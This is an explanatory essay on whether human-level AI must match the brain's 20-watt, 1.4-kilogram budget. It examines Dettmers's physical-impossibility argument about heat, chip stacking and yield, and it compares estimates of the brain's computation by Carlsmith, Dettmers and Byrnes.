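# Must human-level artificial intelligence fit the human brain's mass and energy budget?

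## The brain's budget and what it would mean to match it

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts. Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine that can do the cognitive work a competent person can do. The computers that run today's AI systems weigh far more than a brain and draw far more power. Some writers conclude from this gap that human-level AI is impossible, or at least very distant. Others reply that a machine that weighed tonnes and used as much electricity as a row of houses would still count if it could do the work. Does human-level AI have to match the brain's mass and power, and if not, what can we learn about AI from the brain's budget?

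### Twenty watts, more or less

The figure for the brain's mass is a rounded average, and the variation around it is too small to matter in a comparison with a rack of servers. *The Influence of Different Factors on Brain Weight*, an autopsy study, found a mean of 1,275 grams in a control group of 267 people, with means of 1,301 grams for the men and 1,215 for the women. People in their twenties averaged 1,329 grams and people over ninety 1,114. For volume, Joe Carlsmith uses roughly 1.5 litres in his 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on how much computing power would match the brain.

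Physiologists can't measure the brain's power use directly, so they calculate it from the glucose and oxygen the brain takes up, which they find by comparing the blood going in with the blood coming out. BioNumbers' *Relationship between oxygen and glucose metabolism in normal young adult human brain* gives the standard measurements, 31 micromoles of glucose and 156 of oxygen per 100 grams of brain per minute. A 1,400-gram brain therefore takes up 434 micromoles of glucose a minute. Burning a mole of glucose completely releases 2,801 kilojoules, so this uptake corresponds to 20 watts. The oxygen measurement gives a slightly lower figure of 17 watts. Each glucose molecule needs six oxygen molecules to burn, so 156 micromoles of oxygen can burn only 26 of the 31 micromoles of glucose.

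The whole body's energy use provides a check on the brain's. *Synapses*, a review of the brain's energy use, reports that a resting 70-kilogram adult consumes 250 millilitres of oxygen a minute. The brain uses 49 millilitres of this, or about 20%, although it makes up only 2% of body weight. A litre of oxygen corresponds to about 20 kilojoules of food energy, so the resting body uses about 83 watts. With meals and movement, the average over an ordinary day is closer to 100 watts.

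BioNumbers' *Percent of resting metabolism that is attributed to brain* traces the 20% share to handbook chapters that Seymour Kety and Louis Sokoloff published in 1957 and 1960. Many other published wattages come from taking a fifth of a different figure for the body's energy use. Scientific American's *Does Thinking Really Hard Burn More Calories?* starts from a resting metabolism of 1,300 kilocalories a day, which is 63 watts, takes 20% to get 12.6, and settles on "around 12 watts". But 1,300 kilocalories is low for an adult; the 83 watts above correspond to about 1,700. The 12-watt figure nevertheless appears in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, a paper that argues from energy supply against machines far more capable than people. *Power of a Human Brain* gives a figure that is too high, 23 watts, because it takes a fifth of a 2,400-kilocalorie diet, which also fuels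 activity such as walking. The top of the range is about 25 watts, given in *Brain death criterion and organ donation* for a brain of 1,450 grams.

Other low figures count something different. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (Georgiev, Kolev and colleagues, 2020) counts only the energy that cells can use, which is 1,235 of the 2,801 kilojoules in a mole of glucose. The rest is lost as heat before it does any work. By that count, the whole brain runs on 9.6 watts. *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020) assigns 0.2 watts to computation in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and more than twenty times as much to sending signals over long distances.

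The brain figure to compare with a computer's rated draw is 20 watts, which counts all the fuel the brain takes in, because the computer's figure includes whatever its power supply, wiring and memory waste. The figures for usable energy are respectable, but comparing 9.6 watts of it with a server's draw at the socket makes the gap look about twice as wide as it is.

The brain also draws close to twenty watts whether it is working hard or resting. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports an analysis by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar's laboratory, which found that a brain working on a demanding task uses only about 5% more energy than a brain at rest, or about one extra watt. Most of the energy goes to upkeep, because neurons have to keep charged particles at the right concentrations on either side of their membranes whether or not they are firing.

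The spread from 12 to 25 watts mostly doesn't matter, since the disputes about AI involve factors of thousands or millions. It can matter when comparing the cost of electricity with wages. A machine that uses 10,000 times as much power as a brain draws 120 kilowatts if the brain uses 12 watts and 200 kilowatts if it uses 20. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs 12 or 20 dollars an hour, and many wages fall between the two.

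### Watts, joules and operations

Power is the rate at which energy is used, and one watt is one joule per second. A 20-watt brain uses 20 watt-hours, or 0.02 kilowatt-hours, in an hour. It uses about 175 kilowatt-hours in a year and a little over 5,000 by the age of thirty.

Comparisons between brains and AI often confuse energy with power. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* compares the more than 1,000 megawatt-hours used to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model, with the brain's 20 watts. The first figure is energy and the second is power, so comparing them requires a length of time. At 20 watts, 1,000 megawatt-hours would run a brain for about 5,700 years.

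The GPT-3 figure is for training, which produces a model from data, rather than inference, which is running the finished model. Training takes far more energy than any single use because it involves running the system many times and adjusting it along the way. Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing about 5 million games. But a developer can train a model once and copy it without limit, while every human brain has to learn for itself. The brain's 20 watts also cover both learning and doing. A fair comparison therefore depends on whether the machine's figure is for training or inference, and on how many copies share the energy used in training.

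Computing is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A machine's speed is its number of FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, and speed divided by power gives FLOP per joule, the standard measure of energy efficiency. Frontier, the fastest supercomputer in the world when *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* appeared in 2023, has a rated speed of 1.685×10¹⁸ FLOP/s and draws 21 million watts, so it does about 80 billion (8×10¹⁰) operations per joule. Its power draw is about a million times the brain's, or six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) greater.

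The brain has no rating in FLOP per joule, because it does not do arithmetic on decimal numbers in any obvious sense. Giving it one requires deciding what counts as an operation. *More than MACs* (2025) counts each signal that arrives at a synapse, the junction between two neurons. With neurons firing 0.7 times a second on average, between 0.1 and 1 quadrillion synapses, and 20 watts of power, the brain handles 3.5 to 35 trillion such events per joule. If one synaptic event were equivalent to one FLOP, the brain would be about 40 to 400 times as efficient as Frontier. Researchers have long disagreed about whether an event is equivalent to one FLOP, a hundred or a hundredth, and the brain's supposed lead in efficiency depends on the answer.

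### The brain as an existence proof

Whatever its rating, the brain does human-level cognitive work with 1.4 kilograms and 20 watts. It is a physical object, so no law of physics forbids human-level intelligence on that budget. Mathematicians call this kind of reasoning an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by giving an example.

The human brain is an existence proof that human-level intelligence can fit within the brain's mass and energy budget, but its existence does not mean that people know how to make another. Nobody built the brain, which grew from a plan that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Birds similarly proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people achieved it.

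The brain's example also leaves open what a 20-watt thinking machine would have to be made of. *Making BREAD*, a review of what AI engineers might borrow from biology, points out that the brain packs its wiring into three dimensions, which current chips do not, and that it keeps most connections local and long-distance ones sparse. Both features save energy. Silicon may be able to copy them, or use others that work as well, or the machine may need a different material, perhaps one closer to living cells.

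Comparing a brain alone with a whole data centre, or a chip alone with a whole person, biases the result, because both brains and chips depend on supporting systems that use energy. A brain needs a heart, lungs and a gut to supply its fuel and remove its heat, and the whole body draws about 100 watts, five times as much as the brain alone. Data centres have a proportionally smaller overhead. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on how much computation civilisation can support, puts a facility's total draw at 1.2 to 1.5 times that of its computing equipment, with cooling and power conversion accounting for much of the difference.

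The brain shows only that 1.4 kilograms and 20 watts can be enough, not that they are necessary or that a system with a thousand times more would fail. The constraints that kept the brain's budget small during evolution, chiefly food, don't apply to an engineer with a grid connection. Twenty watts may not be the minimum either. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, calls the energy use of brain computation "merely a proof of existence" and thinks that far more efficient systems could well do the same mental tasks. Carlsmith agrees that the brain is far from the only physical system that could perform these tasks, though it is the only one known to do so.

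### Three claims that come apart

The question "Can a machine match the brain?" can therefore mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement comes from people using evidence about one to answer another.

The same-budget claim is that people can build human-level AI within the brain's budget of about 1.4 kilograms and 20 watts. The any-budget claim is that they can build it with whatever mass and power humanity can supply. The affordability claim is that they can run it for less than it costs to employ a person for the same work. The denials of these claims differ just as much. For example, saying that nobody can build human-level AI that runs on 20 watts is a far weaker statement than saying that nobody can build it at all.

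A hypothetical machine weighs 2 tonnes, draws 50 kilowatts including cooling, and does the work of one competent person at that person's speed. It has about 1,400 times the mass of a brain and 2,500 times the power draw. If it is the best machine anybody will ever build, the same-budget claim is false by more than three orders of magnitude in both mass and power.

The any-budget claim is true because the machine exists, and there could be many of them. In a forecast included in *TokWatt* (2026), a database of AI energy use, the market research firm Gartner expects data centres to use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, 31% of it in servers built for AI. Those servers would draw an average of 20 gigawatts, enough to run 400,000 of the invented machines.

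Whether the machine is affordable depends partly on how many hours it works. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, it uses 5 dollars of electricity an hour. If it costs a million dollars, lasts five years and works day and night, the purchase price adds about 23 dollars an hour, for a total of about 28. That is cheaper than an employee who costs 50 dollars an hour, so the affordability claim is true. If the machine works only 40 hours a week and is switched off the rest of the time, the purchase price alone comes to 96 dollars an hour and the claim is false, even though the machine's mass and power draw have not changed.

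For larger machines, one of the other two claims can be true while the other is false. At 50 megawatts the electricity costs 5,000 dollars an hour, so few employers would want the machine, yet a single large data centre could power several. The any-budget claim fails only if the machine needs far more power. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the world's total energy use at about 2×10¹³ watts. A machine that needed 50 terawatts, a million times as much as the 50-megawatt machine, would use two and a half times the world's total.

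If the same-budget claim is true, so is the any-budget claim, because humanity can supply 20 watts. But the machine might still be unaffordable. A 20-watt device that cost a billion dollars to make would match the brain but be too expensive to replace workers. Some definitions of AGI include low cost, and under those a machine must be affordable to count as "human-level".

Showing that silicon will never match the brain's efficiency would refute the same-budget claim for silicon, but not the other two claims. To conclude from this that human-level AI is impossible, an argument needs a further premise about how large a budget the machine is allowed.

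## The argument from twenty watts to impossibility

The argument from the brain's budget to the impossibility of human-level AI has four premises:

1. Human-level intelligence needs about as much computation as the brain performs.
2. The brain performs an enormous amount of computation.
3. Silicon cannot supply that amount at the brain's density and power.
4. No other route is available.

The argument's conclusion is that nobody can build human-level AI. The fullest statement of the argument is a pair of comments by Tim Dettmers, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington who had worked on splitting AI training across many processors. He wrote that AGI would be "physically impossible with classical computers", meaning all computers except quantum ones. He posted the comments in *Forecasting thread AI timelines* (2020), a discussion on the forum LessWrong in which participants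 plotted when they expected human-level AI. The combined forecast, weighted by readers' votes, had a median of June 2047.

### Dettmers's version

Dettmers supports the first premise with an analogy to animals. He argues that the energy a mammal can take in limits its intelligence, and that computing power limits AI in the same way. He bases the second premise on his own 2015 calculation that the brain's algorithms need at least 10²¹ FLOP/s.

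He argues mainly for the third premise. He writes that the brain packs its computation many orders of magnitude more densely than any classical computer people will ever design, and does it on about 20 watts. Silicon packed that densely would overheat. Even if engineers could cool it, they could not manufacture it, because stacking circuits in layers ruins too many of the finished chips. He adds that no structure can be smaller than an atom, that finer printed features have more flaws, and that signals cannot travel faster than light. He expected chips to reach such limits within a couple of years and thought capability could realistically grow by another two orders of magnitude, but no more.

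For the fourth premise, he considers building a brain out of biological material. People would first have to understand the brain at the level of its proteins and then learn to coordinate proteins from scratch. He thinks they never will, because the instruments that measure such small, tightly packed things are too large to fit among them. This is a reasonable objection to designing a brain part by part, but a weaker one to growing a brain, since every embryo does that without anybody understanding the proteins. Still, nobody has grown neural tissue in a laboratory with anything close to human-level abilities.

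He makes one exception, for quantum computers, which lose information easily and need error correction. His forecast depends on how fast the resources needed for that correction grow with the size of the machine. If they grow exponentially, he expects quantum computers to be useful for chemistry but not for AI. If they grow more slowly, he expects quantum computers to overtake classical ones in 2035 and to be vastly more powerful than all classical computers before them by 2037. Even then, loading enough data into such a machine might be too slow. His forecast therefore peaked in 2035 to 2037 and showed nothing after that, until a friend advised him to show "never" as probability after 2100.

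As far as Dettmers knows, the brain gains little, if anything, from quantum computing. He therefore accepts that ordinary physical processes can produce human-level intelligence at room temperature or a little above. When he calls AGI physically impossible, he means that people cannot manufacture a machine that does what the brain does.

He also defines AGI more strictly than as the ability to do a competent person's cognitive work. His AGI must make no "silly" mistakes and must respond reasonably to any problem. He says that if AGI could make stupid mistakes and only had to solve problems better than people on average, he would roughly agree with the forecast of Ethan Perez, another participant in the thread. Perez gave a 25% chance that existing techniques would produce AGI between 2024 and 2037, and an 85% chance that AGI would arrive by any route before 2100.

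That is a large concession, because competent people make silly mistakes and keep their jobs. A machine that outperformed them on average could do a great deal of human cognitive work while failing Dettmers's test. If silicon can supply enough computation for that machine, the physical limits matter only to the extra computation needed to remove the silly mistakes. Dettmers does not say how much that is, and nothing about heat or manufacturing suggests that it must be more than silicon can provide.

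In the discussion of Byrnes (2021), *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, a reply to the 2015 calculation, a reader pointed out another weakness in the first premise. The computation needed to simulate a brain is an upper bound on what human-level intelligence needs, because simulation is one way of getting it. An impossibility argument needs a lower bound, which would show that no method can use less computation. The reader's example is convolution, which slides a small pattern across an image and looks for matches. If some part of the brain does this by brute force, a programmer can get the same answer with a fast Fourier transform, which takes far fewer steps on large inputs.

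Byrnes disputes the figure of 10²¹ but does not address the separate step from that figure to a limit on machines. Someone who thinks the brain does a million times less computation than Dettmers believes can still ask whether silicon could do that much in 1.4 kilograms on 20 watts.

### Why a solid block of logic overheats

The brain spreads its 20 watts through about 1.4 litres of tissue, or 14 watts per litre. Blood cools all of this tissue. About three-quarters of a litre flows through the brain each minute, and carrying off 20 watts warms the blood by only about 0.4 °C.

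A chip produces its heat in a thin layer of transistors and loses most of it through one face, to a metal plate or a liquid-cooled block. Today's accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic for neural networks, give off roughly 50 to 100 watts per square centimetre. A flat chip can shed that much heat because no part of it is far from the cooler.

If an engineer ground such chips down to a twentieth of a millimetre and stacked them to fill the volume of a brain, the result would be a cube 11 centimetres on a side with about 2,200 layers. At 50 watts per square centimetre of each layer, the cube would produce 14 megawatts of heat, two-thirds of the power the supercomputer Frontier draws. If the heat had to leave through the cube's outer faces, each square centimetre would have to pass more than 18 kilowatts, about three times what leaves the same area of the sun's surface. Cooling the cube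 by pumping water through it, as the body pumps blood through the brain, would take 67 litres per second even if the water warmed by 50 °C.

The trouble begins well before 2,200 layers. Say that each of N layers gives off q watts per square centimetre, that the stack has a cooler on one side only, and that heat meets the same resistance r each time it crosses from one layer to the next. The boundary beside the cooler carries the heat of all N layers, the next one carries the heat of N − 1, and so on. Adding up the temperature steps, the farthest layer is hotter than the cooler by

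q × r × N(N + 1)/2.

If each layer produces 50 watts per square centimetre and adds a thermal resistance of 0.1 °C for each watt per square centimetre (round numbers for illustration), a single layer runs 5 °C above the cooler. The hottest layer runs 15 °C above the cooler in a stack of two, 50 °C in a stack of four and 275 °C in a stack of ten. Doubling the number of layers in a tall stack roughly quadruples the temperature rise.

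An engineer can turn the power down to compensate, but each layer's power must fall faster than the number of layers rises, so a taller stack can give off less total heat than a shorter one. Running the chips slowly at a lower voltage uses less energy per operation, which recovers some of the lost computing, but past a certain height the extra layers make the stack slower.

*Opportunities and Challenges for 3D Systems and Their Design*, an article from the early years of chip stacking that appeared online in 2025, identifies the same problem. It considered two-layer stacks manageable but expected temperature differences to keep growing if engineers added more layers at the same power density. Thinning the layers adds to the problem because thin silicon spreads heat sideways less well. In the article's comparison, the hottest point was about 50 °C hotter in thinned layers at the same power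 density.

Heat is still a problem when engineers stack one logic chip on another, as *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (Barua, Udoy and Aziz, 2026) describes. The busiest parts of the two chips may line up vertically, so their hot spots add up. Heat also makes transistors leak more current, which produces more heat, and in extreme cases the temperature rises uncontrollably. A stack also contains many joints between materials, and even a perfectly clean joint resists the flow of heat.

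Designers can partly relieve the heat problem in stacked chips by arranging the circuits so that hot parts do not sit above one another, or by using insulating layers that conduct heat better. Barua and colleagues report that both help. Designers can also lay the chips side by side on a shared base, so that no hot chip is buried under another, but neighbouring chips still warm each other and some of the density of stacking is lost.

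Dettmers is therefore right that engineers cannot build a brain-sized block of present-day logic and run it at normal speed. It would draw 14 megawatts and overheat. On 20 watts it would stay cool, but nearly all its transistors would be switched off and it could compute very little. At Frontier's efficiency, 20 watts supports about 1.6×10¹² FLOP/s, more than eight orders of magnitude below Dettmers's figure for the brain. Both problems arise because silicon uses too much energy per operation, so more efficient chips would compute more on 20 watts, and engineers could also pack them more tightly.

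### How many layers can manufacturers stack?

Dettmers's manufacturing objection would remain even if heat were no problem. A chip factory's yield is the share of its products that work. If each layer has an independent 99% chance of being good, and one bad layer ruins the stack, the yield is 89% for 12 layers and about one in four billion for 2,200. Spare circuits can save a stack with a few faults, and a brain-like machine might tolerate many more, as brains tolerate the death of neurons. But nobody could make a working 2,200-layer stack by today's methods without tolerating some faults.

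In 2020 Dettmers supported this point with the example of memory chips. He wrote that three-dimensional memory had only "a couple of layers extra", and that its yield was so low that making it was almost uneconomic. He did not think manufacturing would get much more reliable, because the tools were already close to their physical limits.

He had a point about some kinds of memory. AnandTech's *Kioxia* reports the memory manufacturer's cost comparison for storage-class memory, which is slower than a computer's main memory but faster than flash. Building it in layers reduces the cost per bit to, at best, 60% of the single-layer cost, at four or five layers. Beyond that the cost rises, because every layer adds processing and chances of failure. Main memory with cells built in three dimensions is also at an early stage. TweakTown's *SK hynix is on its way to dream memory* reports a 56% yield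 for the company's experimental version.

Flash memory, the kind in phones and solid-state drives, had already gone much further. AnandTech's *Flash Memory at ISSCC 2021* (2021) describes designs with 162 and more than 170 layers. Manufacturers make flash by laying down many layers and then cutting holes through all of them together, so they do not have to repeat the most expensive steps for each layer. Adding layers still lengthens fabrication, lowers yield and makes it difficult to keep a hole uniform from top to bottom, according to Kioxia's *Electronic Design FAQ*. But in Kioxia's comparison, the cost per bit of flash levels off beyond ten layers, without the rise that makes the other kind uneconomic. The product was plainly viable, and Semiconductor Engineering's *3D NAND's Vertical Scaling Race* gives a forecast of $57 billion for sales of all such flash in 2021.

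The most important stacked memory for AI is high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers make its chips separately, stack them, join them with vertical wires and place the stack beside a processor. Nvidia's A100, a leading accelerator when Dettmers wrote, already had 40 gigabytes of it. By 2025 designers were working with taller stacks. *A3D-MoE* (2025), which proposes a chip for running language models, uses a stack of 12 layers.

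Accelerators with high-bandwidth memory are now mass-produced. If each accelerator and its share of the server draw 1.5 kilowatts, the 20 gigawatts of AI servers in Gartner's 2026 forecast would include about 13 million accelerators. Most carry several stacks of this memory, so tens of millions of stacks are probably in use. In a December 2025 essay, Dettmers himself counts high-bandwidth memory among the features that improved GPUs.

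His remark about yields therefore no longer holds as a general claim about memory. But manufacturers may not be able to stack logic in the same way, because memory chips give off much less heat than the processors beside them. In the A3D-MoE design, for example, the logic sits underneath the 12 memory layers, which block its heat from escaping, so the designers had to limit the chip's power to keep the memory below 95 °C. Even 170 layers are far fewer than the thousands that would fill the volume of a brain.

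Perez had suggested, based largely on conversations with Dettmers, that language models would run into hardware limits at about a thousand times the size of GPT-3. Another participant in the 2020 thread replied that the obstacle was the technologies then in use, not physical law, and that there was still plenty of room for larger systems. The participant recommended stacked memory and chiplets, which are small chips joined into one large processor. Both have since become standard in accelerators. Neither brings silicon near the brain's density, but the participant was discussing how large a computer people could build, which does not depend on matching that density.

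### Which claim the premises support

If all four premises are true, they refute the same-budget claim. The third premise is about that budget, and the evidence on heat and stacking supports it for today's silicon. Whether it will always hold depends on how much less energy each operation could use.

The premises do not refute the any-budget claim, because the heat limit applies to each square centimetre of silicon and the total area is not fixed. The silicon in the 14-megawatt cube would cover 28 square metres if laid flat, enough for 35,000 chips of eight square centimetres each. Each chip would give off 400 watts, which ordinary coolers can handle. Computation that would destroy a brain-sized block can run in a large building, on less than a thousandth of the power Gartner expects AI servers to draw in 2026. Yield also matters less when the chips are separate, because the factory can throw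 away the bad ones.

The affordability claim depends on prices, which the four premises leave out. A commenter on Byrnes's post observed that physical limits cap what a technology can do, but manufacturers can keep making it cheaper after its performance stops improving.

Refuting the any-budget claim requires a fifth premise, that a machine cannot make up for its lower density and efficiency by being larger. Dettmers considers the objection that people could build more hardware, and replies that the speed of light and networking overhead set a maximum size for a cluster of processors, beyond which adding more makes it slower. This claim concerns communication between chips, and it could be false even if everything he says about heat and stacking is true. He also allows that machines might exceed human computing power by exploiting physical dimensions that are limited in brains. He expects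 the result to be very different from a human mind, perhaps superior in many respects, and declines to call it AGI.

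## How much computation the brain performs

Dettmers's argument depends on an estimate that the brain performs 10²¹ FLOP/s. Other published estimates go as low as 10¹², a billionth as much. Today's silicon computes about as efficiently as the brain if the low estimate is right, but hundreds of millions of times less efficiently if the high one is.

The most detailed estimate is Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, for which Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. He estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. Like the computation needed for a simulation, this is an upper bound. He compares it to working out how many bricks would be enough to replace the steel in an existing bridge, though a better design might need far fewer.

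### Four ways to estimate it

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the work of imitating the signals that brain cells send one another. When a neuron fires, an electrical pulse called a spike travels to its synapses and changes the voltage of the neurons on the other side. The basic sum is

synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse.

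Carlsmith takes the brain to have between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second on average. In the simplest model, each arrival costs one FLOP, which adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. He allows up to 100 FLOP for complications. One of these is that a synapse's effect rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds, which another researcher costs at 40 FLOP. The two ends of the range are then

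10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Many older estimates assumed about 100 spikes per neuron per second, which would raise both ends of the range at least a hundredfold. The brain's energy supply makes that rate very unlikely. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who found that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and that 13 would use more than the whole body does.

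A simulation must also calculate when each neuron fires. Depending on the model, this takes between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron, or again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. The top of that range is for the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of charged particles through a neuron's membrane every tenth of a millisecond. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to think that much detail unnecessary. The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate because nobody knows how the brain learns, but several models of learning fall within the same range.

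The brain also signals through chemicals that spread between cells, direct electrical connections, and glia, its non-neuronal cells. Carlsmith doubts that these add much to the brain's total computation, because most are slower, less precise or rarer than ordinary spikes. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only 3% of a neuron's energy, which would be surprising if glia did most of the brain's computing.

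The range could still be too low. It counts work at a synapse only when a spike arrives, and a simulation that had to update every synapse each millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s before any complications. A single neuron might also do more computation than these models include. David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to match a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron's behaviour. *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron*, a forum post about the result, reports that a close match took five to eight layers and usually about 1,000 artificial neurons. At roughly 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, the whole brain would need 10²¹ FLOP/s, the same as Dettmers's figure.

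The forum post also notes that using models of biological neurons to simulate artificial ones might involve a similar overhead. Imitating one kind of device with another often takes a lot of computation, and that amount is a poor measure of how much useful work the original was doing.

The range may also be too high. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's activity, so modelling each one may be unnecessary. Evolution also had to build the brain out of living cells and could not start over with a new design. Carlsmith finds these arguments more persuasive than the arguments that the range is too low.

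His functional method starts from a part of the brain whose function computers can roughly replicate, and scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, does the equivalent of 10⁹ calculations a second to detect edges and motion. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so Moravec's figure implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the whole brain. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion, and neural networks that predict its output use 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

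Carlsmith also applies the method to the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to label ten images a second, about as fast as a person can recognise them. He then has to guess how much of the visual cortex does comparable work, and how much more computation the classifier would need to match human vision. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, he calls these guesses "very made-up". They produce an estimate of 10¹³ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which weakly supports the mechanistic range.

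The limit method divides the brain's 20 watts by the Landauer limit, the minimum energy dissipated by erasing a bit, which gives a ceiling of about 7×10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more than this, but the argument is not conclusive, because the brain need not do anything resembling ordinary FLOP.

The communication method measures how fast the brain moves information and infers how much arithmetic would go with it. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* counts a spike crossing a synapse as one step along a link in a network, and puts the brain at 18 trillion to 640 trillion steps a second. Eight leading supercomputers did 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each such step per second. A brain with the same ratio would do the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, made a looser comparison with a single Nvidia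 V100 accelerator and found the brain's communication no better than the chip's, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith did not check either estimate, and the gap between them is a reason not to rely on the method.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He stresses that the science is far from settled. At the time, a V100 GPU cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so ten of them could have supplied 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about $100,000. Matching the brain would also require enough memory, fast enough access to it, and software that nobody had yet written.

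### Where 10²¹ comes from

Dettmers reached his much higher figure in 2015 by giving each neuron far more to do. A neuron receives its inputs through dendrites, fibres that branch like the roots of a tree. Dendrites can produce spikes of their own, which amplify signals in neighbouring branches. He therefore compares a single neuron to a small convolutional network, the kind of AI system that was then best at recognising images. His calculation is

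8.6×10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) = 1.075×10²¹ FLOP/s.

The factors are:

- **8.6×10¹⁰:** the number of neurons in the brain.
- **200:** the number of times per second that the calculation runs for each neuron.
- **10,000 × 5:** the number of synapses on a neuron, times five recent time steps whose input still matters.
- **5 × 50 × 5:** five branches on each of 50 dendrites, again times five time steps.

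Dettmers calls the result a lower bound because it leaves out learning, glia, electrical synapses and the many ways proteins and genes alter a neuron's behaviour.

The factor of 200 is doubtful. Dettmers gives 200 spikes a second as the average firing rate, which is at least 200 times Carlsmith's figure and, by Lennie's calculation, far more than the body could fuel. In his reply, Byrnes reads it more generously as a simulation that advances in steps of five milliseconds. But that reading doesn't fit the five time steps, which Dettmers got by dividing the 80 to 200 milliseconds people take to recognise an object reliably into video frames of a thirtieth of a second. At 200 steps a second, five steps cover only 25 milliseconds. Using the same step length for both numbers could raise or lower the total, by less than a factor of a hundred.

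Byrnes's own objections make a much larger difference. He asks why the calculation multiplies synapses by branches when each synapse sits on only one branch. With 10,000 synapses and 250 branches, it does separate work for 2.5 million pairs. A simulation could instead process each synapse once and then combine the results branch by branch. That takes about 10,250 steps, roughly 250 times fewer.

He makes a similar point about time. Dettmers pairs each of five past moments at the synapse with each of five past moments at the branch, which multiplies the work by 25. A program can instead store the neuron's current state and update it at each step, just as a bank can calculate a new balance from the old one without adding up every past deposit. Most synapses have also received nothing for hundreds of milliseconds, so a program can skip them, which cuts the work by another factor of ten or so.

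Together these changes reduce the figure by a factor of about 50,000, from 10²¹ to 2×10¹⁶, which is inside Carlsmith's range. Byrnes asks readers not to treat the result as his estimate of the brain's computation, because he was only arguing against the original figure. In a note added in December 2025, he wrote that he was more confident than ever in this part of his reply.

Dettmers's estimate depends heavily on multiplying each neuron's synapses by its branches. For example, Purkinje cells, which are large neurons in the cerebellum at the back of the brain, make up fewer than one in 800 neurons. The brain has only about 100 million of them, but Dettmers gives each about 100,000 synapses and 10,000 branches. By his method, they alone would need 5×10²⁰ FLOP/s, nearly half his total for the whole brain. Adding the synapses and branches instead, with nothing else changed, reduces the figure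 for Purkinje cells to about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

Some of the biology that Dettmers left out might push the total back up, but several of the processes on his list, such as changes in which genes are active, take minutes or hours, so a simulation would not have to update them 200 times a second. Byrnes adds that an intricate mechanism may do a simple job. Biologists have struggled for generations to understand the circuits of neurons that produce regular rhythms, yet a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code. The 10²¹ figure may still be about right for some very detailed simulation, but there is no good support for treating it as the minimum that human-level intelligence requires.

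### Emulating the brain and doing what it does

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) distinguishes emulating the brain from building a machine that does what the brain does. It gives the example of a laptop multiplying two numbers. The laptop can do this in a few steps with its own processor. It can also simulate a pocket calculator transistor by transistor and have the simulated calculator multiply them, which gives the same answer but takes orders of magnitude more work.

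Video game consoles show how much faster a computer may need to be to imitate another machine exactly. The Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, people could play its games on 25-megahertz PCs, using emulators that took shortcuts and sometimes got details wrong. By 2011, a programmer trying to reproduce the console's behaviour perfectly was struggling to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, about a thousand times as fast as the original machine. Simulating every transistor was harder still, and Byrnes reports that even the fastest computers of 2011 couldn't do it at full speed for *Pong*, a game from 1972.

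The computation needed to emulate a brain also depends on how much detail the emulation keeps. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave estimates from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a model of how groups of neurons behave, to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, for a model of the random motion of single molecules. Carlsmith reports that most of the people they polled at a workshop on emulation thought the necessary level of detail would take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. These figures are higher than his own because an emulation has to copy how the brain works, while his are for a machine that only has to do the same tasks.

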